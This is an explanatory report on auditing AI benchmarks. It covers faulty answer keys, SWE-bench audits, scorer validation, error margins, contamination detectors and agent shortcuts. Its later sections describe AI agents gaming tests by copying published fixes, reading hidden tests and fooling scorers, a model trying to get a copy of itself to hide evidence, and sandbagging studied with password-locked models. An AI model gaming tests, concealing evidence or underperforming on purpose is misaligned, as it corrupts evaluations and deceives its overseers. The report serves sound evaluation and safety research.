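Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the success rate of very weak models, and d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. The researchers fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if the second version, in which success falls as ability rises, fits better. They report that 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 per cent were wrong or had no single best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the unflagged items.

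GPT-5.4 assigned the labels behind those figures, and experts did not review the full set. GPT-5.4 may share the mistakes of the other strong models whose disagreement with the key caused items to be flagged. Strong models can also converge on a tempting wrong answer while weak ones guess, and Land and Bikel say that response data cannot distinguish this from a wrong key. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, with 91.5 per cent precision in the top 200. An outsider could do this in a spreadsheet.

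These methods can still miss most of the flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several warning signs with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions. Each sign caught between two and four of the nine questions that experts had marked as flawed. Flawed items are especially easy to miss when every model's answer is marked correct. *Jais 3* removed 5.3 per cent of 69,168 items, but reviewed only those that at least one strong model got wrong. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review both the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all 21 models got right. The experts removed 2 of these questions and sent 19 back for revision.

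Flagging is a good way to find errors, but the error rate among flagged items isn't the benchmark's error rate. To estimate the benchmark's rate, an auditor has to sample the unflagged items too and weight the two rates by the size of each group. OpenAI's best-known audit is an example of the problem, because it covers only one of the groups.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. It called this set SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted scores on it in most major model launches.

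In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

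| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, an algebra library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

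OpenAI says that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown clearly supports only 54.3 per cent (75 tasks), because it doesn't show whether the seven "other" flaws also cause tests to reject correct solutions.

Neither figure applies to all 500 tasks. A test that rejects correct patches makes a task hard to pass, so by choosing tasks that o3 often failed, OpenAI also chose tasks with such tests. If q is the share of flawed tasks among the 362 that it didn't audit, the overall share is

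0.276 × 0.594 + 0.724 × q = 0.164 + 0.724q

If q were 5 per cent, the total would be 20 per cent. The audit was also unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests so weak that they accept wrong patches, because o3 would usually have passed those tasks.

### What training exposure adds

Strict tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found signs that exposure in training can raise them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework the task comes from.

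OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples show that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

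The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can guess the function name that the tests require, while an equally capable model that hasn't memorized it cannot. The 82 flawed tasks therefore favor models that have seen the fix. If the tasks were simply impossible, every model would lose the same 16.4 points and the ranking would not change.

### Has anyone outside OpenAI confirmed it?

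OpenAI develops some of the models that the benchmark scores, and it had selected the 500 tasks itself. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recheck the 82.

They can still examine the benchmark afresh. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of all 500 tasks and judge whether the tests would pass every reasonable correct fix. A task counted as too strict only if both models thought some such fix would fail. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. The share was 85 per cent among tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, but 5 per cent among tasks that at least 90 per cent of them had solved. This supports OpenAI's finding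 about the hard tasks and shows that applying the 59.4 per cent figure to the rest would be misleading.

Aggarwal and Hu then asked Claude to loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 per cent now passed. Looser tests also let some bad patches through, so for comparison they had Claude loosen the tests on unflagged tasks, where 29 per cent passed. The gap suggests that many of the original rejections were unfair, though some of the patches in the 61 per cent surely deserved to fail.

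The opposite fault, accepting incorrect patches, seems common as well. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20 per cent of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed that advice. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help, and the most common problem was tests that barely checked the required feature. In one task, from a project called flipt, the tests wrongly required an "is not one of" check to return false for a value that was not in the list.

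In July 2026 OpenAI came to much the same view. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent of the 731). OpenAI put the share at about 30 per cent and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

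The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so any flaws among the other 445 went uncounted. Other audits give different totals:

- A reader who replied to the LessWrong post had checked the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.
- Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35 per cent for strict tests alone, although they had no suitable Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms.
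- Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI, the benchmark's maker, and the company Reflection AI, repaired or dropped 480 tasks, which is 66 per cent.

That last figure is far worse than OpenAI's because it includes 268 tasks, out of 480, that had faults in the grading files or the computer environment, or minor changes that fixed no defect. The other 212, or 29 per cent of the benchmark, had instructions or tests that were wrong, too vague or too weak, or that gave the solution away. That share is very close to OpenAI's estimate, so the audits agree fairly well that about a third of the tasks were unsound. They agree less about the cause. The LessWrong author mostly found lenient tests, while Aggarwal and Hu, who looked only for strict ones, found many.

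The scores should have raised suspicion. OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on Pro rose in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, could account for about 69 of these. The model may have passed the others by guessing what the tests required, or by remembering or finding the fix. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

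After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept. Some of the improvement came from instructions that now state what the tests require. A check of 27 tasks with repaired instructions included 18 that every earlier set-up had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

### Does the scorer mark correctly?

An answer to a sound question can still be scored incorrectly. In a GSM8K problem about how much Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, Truong and colleagues found that the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices with two decimals. They judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, to be invalid, about 28 of them because of scoring errors.

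Testers increasingly use another model to score answers, because it can recognise a correct answer even when the wording is unfamiliar. To validate a model scorer, an evaluator collects real answers from several models, including near misses, and has at least two experts grade them without seeing the scorer's marks. The evaluator first checks how often the experts agree with each other. If they often disagree, the marking rules are probably too vague for any scorer to follow.

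Raw agreement can flatter a scorer. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 answers and a useless scorer passes all 100. It agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives a "pass". For the useless scorer both are 0.90, so κ is 0.

Aggarwal and Hu first tried their two-model panel on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agents' results had marked as either too strict or fine. The panel caught 100 of the 112 tasks marked too strict (89 per cent) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 marked fine (4 per cent). It agreed with the earlier labels on 190 of the 206 tasks, a raw agreement of 0.92. Chance would give 0.50, so κ is 0.84.

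That is high, but Aggarwal and Hu had picked clear cases, such as tasks on which all three human reviewers agreed. The two models also agreed well on these cases, with a κ of 0.82, but their κ fell to 0.61 across the whole of SWE-bench Verified, which includes unclear cases. An evaluator should therefore validate a scorer on the same mix of answers it will score in use.

A few experiments need no experts. The evaluator can submit the same answer twice, reword a correct answer, or add a small error to one, and see whether the mark changes only when it should. *Veritas* (2026) reports such experiments on several benchmarks for AI agents. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its scorer, and on 72 of its 500 tasks the mark changed even though the input was identical. On 47 tasks the scorer rejected a correct paraphrase. On 27 of 82 tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, an ordinary scoring program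 accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

The evaluator should report false passes and false failures separately for each model. Errors that affect some models more than others can change the ranking, while an error that affects every model equally lowers all the scores together. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K that found about 5 per cent of questions invalid. After the revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second place.

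### How the test is run

Two testers can give the same model the same questions, mark them with the same key and still get different scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports findings on why this happens from Epoch AI, a research organisation. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and use different settings for temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.

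An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Dan and colleagues ran three newer open models with three scaffolds each on their repaired tasks and found smaller gaps of 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Two of those models scored at least 95 per cent with every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

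The company that hosts the model can matter even more. Anyone may run an open model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, through 15 providers. On GPQA Diamond it scored around 80 per cent through the best provider and below 40 through the worst. The causes included cut-off replies, length limits lower than advertised, and settings that were never passed to the model. An outsider who reran a developer's test through a bad provider might wrongly accuse the developer of inflating its score.

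Developers see such gaps too. According to The Decoder, the AI company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of AI agents, between its own interface to the model and standard ones. A score from the developer's own software may be better evidence of what the model can do, while a shared set-up allows a fairer comparison with other companies' models. Either score would mislead if reported without a description of the set-up.

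Dan and colleagues report scores for a "system", meaning a model with its scaffold and its setting for how long it reasons. An outside evaluator needs the exact prompt, the model version, the provider, the time and token limits, and the number of attempts. If a developer won't supply these, the evaluator can run several reasonable set-ups and publish the range. Rerunning failures caused by crashes or empty replies also helps. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs that had failed only because the agent edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change.

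### How much of a difference is chance?

Even a perfect set-up leaves sampling error, because 500 items are only some of the items that the maker could have chosen. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 80 per cent on 500 items is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 80 per cent give or take 3.5 points. The margin is wider on smaller tests. Dan and colleagues also offer a set of 51 especially hard tasks, where a score of 90 per cent has a margin of about 8 points.

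The formula covers only sampling error. If a sixth of the items have faulty tests, adding more items of the same kind will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Comparing two models on the same items calls for a different calculation. Suppose model A gets 410 of 500 right and model B gets 400, a lead of 2 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of 4.9 points on the difference, so the lead looks like noise. But both models faced the same easy and hard items, and only the items on which they disagree can tell them apart. If A alone solves b items and B alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is

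SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If A alone solves 15 items and B alone solves 5, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points and the lead is probably real. If those counts are 35 and 25, the lead is still 2 points but the margin is 3.0. An outsider therefore needs both models' results on every item, which developers often don't publish. In the scaffold study, Kimi K3 scored 97.7 per cent with one scaffold and 96.0 with another. The difference was significant in the paired comparison, although two unrelated samples of 642 tasks could easily differ by that much.

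All of these formulas also assume that the items are independent. Tasks from the same software project often aren't, because a model that knows the project well will tend to pass many of them. If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 500 items in groups of 10 and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.67. The margin on a score of 80 per cent rises from 3.5 points to 5.9, as if the test had only about 180 independent items. The 642 repaired Pro tasks come from just 11 projects, but Dan and colleagues treat every task as independent, so their published intervals are probably too narrow.

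## Was the score earned by the intended ability or by a shortcut?

A score may still mislead after an auditor has corrected the answer key, validated the scorer and calculated the margin of error, because the model may have used a shortcut. A shortcut is any way to get the marks without the ability the test claims to measure. A model that only answers questions can remember the answers from training. An agent can open files, run code and often search the web, so it may also find the answers during the test or interfere with the scoring.

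### Has the model seen the questions?

The simplest form of contamination is a test item that appears word for word in the training data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes this from items that reappear in different words or with extra text in front. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites experiments in which masked or noisy copies of test items raised scores almost as much as unaltered copies did.

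Most large models have probably met the famous benchmarks in some form, so an evaluator mainly wants to know how much of the score depends on it. These are the usual ways to find out:

| Check | What the evaluator needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the items | The training data | It misses reworded or translated copies, and a copy may not have affected any answer |
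| Write fresh items of matched difficulty | People who can write them, and ordinary access to the model | The new items may simply be harder |
| Compare items published before and after the training cutoff | Dated items and a reliable cutoff date | The later items may be harder, or the date wrong |
| Reword the old items | Ordinary access to the model | The new wording may be less clear, and a memorised method still works |

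Outsiders can search the training data only if the developer has published it, as the makers of the open models Pythia and OLMo 2 have. They can run the other checks through a chat interface.

Ulurmak and Kurban describe GSM1K, a set of new problems that Scale AI researchers wrote and matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some leading models scored about the same on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on GSM1K. The size of the drop was also related to how predictable GSM8K's text was to a model, which fits with contamination but doesn't rule out other causes.

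An evaluator can check whether the new items are harder by giving both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the old set came out. Suppose the suspect model scores 92 per cent on the old items and 84 on the new ones, and the older model scores 60 and 57. Difficulty may then account for about 3 of the suspect model's 8-point drop, which leaves about 5 points that may come from its exposure to the old items in training. This estimate is approximate, because the same increase in difficulty may lower a strong model's score by more or less than a weak model's.

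Comparing a model's scores on older and newer items has a similar problem, because the newer items may be harder. Testing several models with different training cutoffs can help. If the problems in a programming contest got harder in June, every model should do worse from June onwards, but if the drop comes from models having seen the older problems in training, each model's score should fall after its own cutoff.

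Rewording a problem sometimes produces unusually direct evidence of memorisation. Suppose the baker in the GSM8K-style example sells 20 loaves in the morning instead of 12, and again half as many in the afternoon. The answer is now 30, so a model that still replies 18 has probably memorised the old problem. A correct reply doesn't rule out a shortcut, though, because the model may have learned the method from a hundred near-copies of the problem.

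### Can a detector replace new questions?

Writing new questions is slow, so researchers have tried to detect from a model's behaviour whether it trained on the old ones. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced one method, CoDeC, which compares how confidently a model predicts the text of an item on its own and after other items from the same dataset. The extra items usually raise the model's confidence on unfamiliar material, but they can lower it on memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. The paper reports an AUC of 99.9 per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a dataset the model trained on above one it didn't, and random guessing would score 50 per cent.

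Other researchers got much worse results. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two rival methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts (60 per cent) were correct. In one experiment, the methods had to distinguish text that Pythia models had trained on from very similar text held out of training. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 cases, but the model had trained on the text in only 16 of them.

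A method called LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of the 32 right. But it needs a comparison set that closely resembles the suspect one and that the model has certainly not seen, and outsiders rarely have such a set. If the two sets differ in style, the method can falsely indicate contamination. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which signals of this general kind were weak in modern models and shifted with small changes in wording.

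These methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, and commercial providers reveal little or nothing about them. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use only the predicted word. They ask the model to continue a document from a chosen point, with and without extracts from similar documents, and check each prediction against the real text. Their score is the share of changed predictions that the extracts worsened. For a patent that a small Pythia model had trained on, the extracts worsened 11 predictions and improved 2, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent from 2025, they worsened 1 and improved 10, for a score of 0.09.

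Across 11 open models, the method had an average AUC of 0.95 and used at most 3,200 short queries per dataset. But the unseen collections were all newer than the seen ones and may have differed in other ways. Lau and colleagues also tried the method on five leading models through commercial interfaces, with little success. The two Claude models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models scored about the same on text they had probably seen as on text from 2026.

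For now, fresh items are better evidence than any of these detectors because they measure the change in the score itself. A detector checks for exposure to the test items in training, which may not have changed any answers. Ulurmak and Kurban advise evaluators to report "no contamination detected" as a finding limited by their method and access, not as proof that the training data was clean.

### When an agent can reach the answer

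An agent can look for a shortcut during the test even when the questions are new. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent still needs the intended ability to earn the score. The protocol includes the scoring and everything the agent can read, change or receive as feedback. Even a permitted web search can make a protocol invalid if searching is enough to pass a test meant to measure something else.

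An earlier checklist for agent benchmarks has two similar requirements, which ddkang explains in *CVE-Bench v2.0*: tasks should contain no shortcuts, and an agent should be marked successful if and only if it completes the task. Shao and colleagues add a procedure for investigating individual runs, in which the auditor asks whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result.

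A score can be valid even when a shortcut was available. One task in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, asks for a fast program to combine tables of data. AutoLab left the expected results where the agent could read them, but the agent ignored them and wrote a real program, so its score stands. A score can also be meaningless when the agent hasn't exploited anything. In WildClawBench, an agent that had to summarise a book chapter read the chapter and then stopped without writing anything, yet the scorer gave it full marks.

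To investigate a run, the auditor needs these records:

- the task's specification, including what the agent may use and what should stay hidden
- the trace, which records what the agent read, wrote and did
- the work that the agent submitted
- the scorer's output.

The trace isn't enough by itself, because an agent may read a hidden file and then make no use of it in the work it submits. To measure how much a shortcut inflated the score, the auditor also needs a comparison:

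G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The most direct way to measure S_intended is to close the shortcut and rerun the task. In one probe that Shao and colleagues built, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, so G, the difference between the two scores, was 0.621.

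They report G for five cases. It ranges from 0.447 to 1.00, with the highest value for the empty chapter summary. Two of the five cases come from problems that EdgeBench's developers found while building that benchmark. Somebody had already noticed a problem in most of the five, so these cases show how much a shortcut can distort a score, but not how much shortcuts usually distort scores.

### What an audit of 2,385 traces found

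Shao and colleagues automated the investigation in a tool called HackDetect. It picks out possibly relevant events from a trace and passes each one to a judge model, usually GPT-5.5, which can look up the related files. The judge must cite evidence for exposure, use and credit. A program then checks that the cited evidence exists.

The researchers applied HackDetect to 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The share of positive traces ranged from 0 to 67.0 per cent, but the samples differ so much that the percentages aren't comparable. These are some of them:

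| Benchmark | Traces | Positive | How to read the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Only runs that passed |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | Includes shortcuts that the agent never used |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Only traces that already looked suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Only traces that already looked suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | No such preselection reported |
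| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | No such preselection reported |

The researchers had preselected suspicious traces for five benchmarks in all, so the rates across all runs of those benchmarks are probably lower. The low figures also call for caution. Five sets of traces had no positives, but four of these come from internal test suites that outsiders cannot rerun to check the result. Those suites seem to belong to Tencent, a Chinese company that develops its own AI models and employs three of the five researchers.

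### The Frontier Science case

OpenAI released Frontier Science in 2025 to test how well models perform scientific research tasks. Shao and colleagues examined 960 runs, split evenly between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, of which 494 passed. HackDetect classified 331 of the passing runs (two thirds) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The rates for the two models were similar (65.0 and 69.7 per cent of passes), which suggests that the benchmark is the main cause.

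To check the tool, people labelled 53 of these traces by hand and found copying in 38. HackDetect flagged 31 traces, and 29 of them were among those 38, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. It missed nine cases and wrongly flagged two, so the true amount of copying may be higher than reported.

That precision wouldn't carry over to a benchmark where copying is rare. HackDetect wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had derived its answer. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 runs, 50 of which involved copying, it would flag about 38 of the 50 but also about 158 of the 950 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. Twelve runs are too few to pin down the error rate, and the benchmarks with no positives suggest it is lower elsewhere. An evaluator should still label some traces by hand from each benchmark before relying on a figure like 4.5 per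 cent. GPT-5.5 was also the default judge, so it may have judged its own runs on Frontier Science.

The estimate of G for this benchmark is less certain than the count. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the rest scored 0.403. The gap of 0.447 is exactly the difference between these two averages, although Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks. Runs were not randomly assigned to find the paper. Papers may be easier to find for some tasks, and agents might have done better on those tasks anyway. Rerunning every task with the source papers blocked would give a more reliable estimate.

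### A scorer that can be fooled, and a score that was inflated

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could use shortcuts to score well on AI benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving a single task, the program scored 100 per cent on five agent benchmarks and roughly 100 per cent on a sixth. It also scored about 98 per cent on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

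In May, the team published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic auditor called BenchJack and tests it on ten benchmarks, some of them not among the first eight. BenchJack directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, look for known types of weakness, and write a program that gets the highest score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

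BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its programs got nearly full marks on nine of the ten benchmarks. The most damaging flaws were general. In some benchmarks the agent and the scorer shared an environment, and in others the scorer relied on output the agent could alter.

This result shows that the scorers can be fooled, but not that any published score is false. That would take evidence that a model used a shortcut and got credit for it. The traces that Shao and colleagues examined suggest that models may favour other shortcuts. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack's program changed the reported test results. But all the positives among the suspicious traces from that benchmark involved a source of answers, such as a published fix, and none involved interference with the scorer. Most of the traces in that study came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so other models may behave differently.

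IQuest-Coder-V1's published score on SWE-bench was inflated. Its makers claimed 81.4 per cent, but Wang and colleagues report that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the software projects' stored histories. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61 per cent, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

An outsider needs only the benchmark's code and a coding agent to look for exploitable flaws, whereas investigating a published score requires the traces, which the developer may not release. Finding flaws is useful even before anyone has exploited them, because the test's makers can fix them. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half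 on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair on those four, the share was below 10 per cent on all of them and zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in those two, but a more capable attacker might.

### How should an evaluator count cheating?

When an agent has clearly used a shortcut, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the run. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

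METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests. The estimate depends enormously on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
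|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. Without cheating, it succeeds three times and fails three times. It cheats in the other four runs. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, so the same ten runs can put this task beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it.

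The right way to score cheating depends on the claim. A customer who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work should count cheating as failure. That is too harsh if the claim is about what the model could do without shortcuts, because it might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. In the example, its success rate without shortcuts could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Discarding the runs with cheating gives a figure in between, but assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. When METR discarded such runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks.

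Counting cheating as success is appropriate when the claim is about whether the model can reach a goal by any means, but only if similar shortcuts exist outside the test. For example, a model that repairs a program by copying the solution from a hidden file in the test could not do the same for a company with a broken program, because the company has no such file.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the two higher estimates are far beyond what the suite can measure well. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

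The better solution is to close the shortcuts and rerun the tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator should therefore publish the instructions, and could run the tasks with and without an explicit ban on the shortcut.

### Is finding a shortcut an ability worth measuring?

Getting past a scorer can take skill. The agent may have to understand unfamiliar software, work out what the scorer checks and find a way around it. The same skills would help someone attack a computer network. If a developer claims that its model is too weak to be dangerous, an evaluator who discards the runs in which the model got past the scorer loses relevant evidence.

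An accidental flaw in a test is a poor measure of an agent's skill at exploiting shortcuts, because nobody chose the flaw's difficulty and exploiting it may only require opening a file. An evaluator should exclude runs that exploited the flaw from a programming score and report them separately, with a description of what the agent did. To measure skill at exploiting shortcuts, test makers can plant shortcuts whose difficulty they know. Shao and colleagues cite several projects that do this, including Hack-Verifiable Environments, which puts detectable shortcuts into interactive tasks.

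An agent's ability to find a shortcut is also different from its willingness to use one. An agent that leaves a planted shortcut alone may have noticed it and kept to the rules, or may have missed it. The trace sometimes shows which, for instance if the agent opens the file with the answers and then solves the task without them. The evaluator can also tell the agent that the shortcut exists and that it may use it. If the agent then uses it easily, lack of skill did not hold it back before.

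METR treats cheating as an undesirable tendency, but it finds some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and told METR about it, which METR takes as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that cheated much less, because that model might have learned to hide it. The reassurance seems weak, since catching obvious cheating is poor evidence that anyone would catch careful cheating. The incidents OpenAI reported even included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR's worry about a later model is easier to accept, because a fall in detected cheating does not by itself show that the newer model's scores owe less to cheating.

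## Would the test detect a property that the system really has?

METR's worry about a model that cheats less applies whenever a test finds no sign of a property. The model may lack the property, or the test may have failed to bring it out, and the developer's decision should depend on which is true. A developer can release a model that is unable to plan a cyberattack, but should hesitate to release one that could plan it with a better prompt.

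### Why a low score proves so little

A score is a lower bound on ability, because better tools, clearer instructions or a little extra training might raise it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful ability. It mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, a behavior nobody discovered until after the system's release.

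*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a bare statement that a model "cannot" do something as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Evaluators can justify their elicitation by publishing how the score changed as they tried harder. In an invented example, a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 35 per cent with tools and 41 per cent after a week of work on the prompts. Three more weeks of work don't raise the score. The plateau suggests that the evaluators have exhausted those methods, though another method might still raise it.

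Evaluators can also compare their effort with the effort an attacker might make. A criminal group might spend six months on a stolen model, so two weeks of prompting would be a poor approximation of its work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point. The developer lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and tools in its policy, but doesn't explain why these would match what an attacker could do.

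All this assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that a model's behaviour cannot establish an upper limit on its ability unless the model cooperates, though the argument covers only the ability to tell things apart. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that it is cooperating. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging and want to know whether their tests could detect it.

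### How a blind trial works

A laboratory checks a new blood test on samples whose infection status it already knows. Evaluators can do the same with planted-property models, which researchers also call model organisms:

1. Builders train some models to have the property and prepare others without it.
2. They confirm that the property is present in the first group and absent from the second.
3. Evaluators who don't know which models are which test them all.
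4. The evaluators record a verdict on every model before anyone reveals the answers.

The test's sensitivity is the share of planted cases that the evaluators catch, and its specificity is the share of clean models that they clear. A trial has to measure both, because an evaluator who flags every model has perfect sensitivity but can't tell planted cases from clean models.

To create a model with a hidden ability, builders often lock the ability behind a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to copy a weak model's answers when the password is missing and a strong model's answers when it is present. One password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The builders can measure the model's full ability with the password, so they know how much ability a good test should uncover without it.

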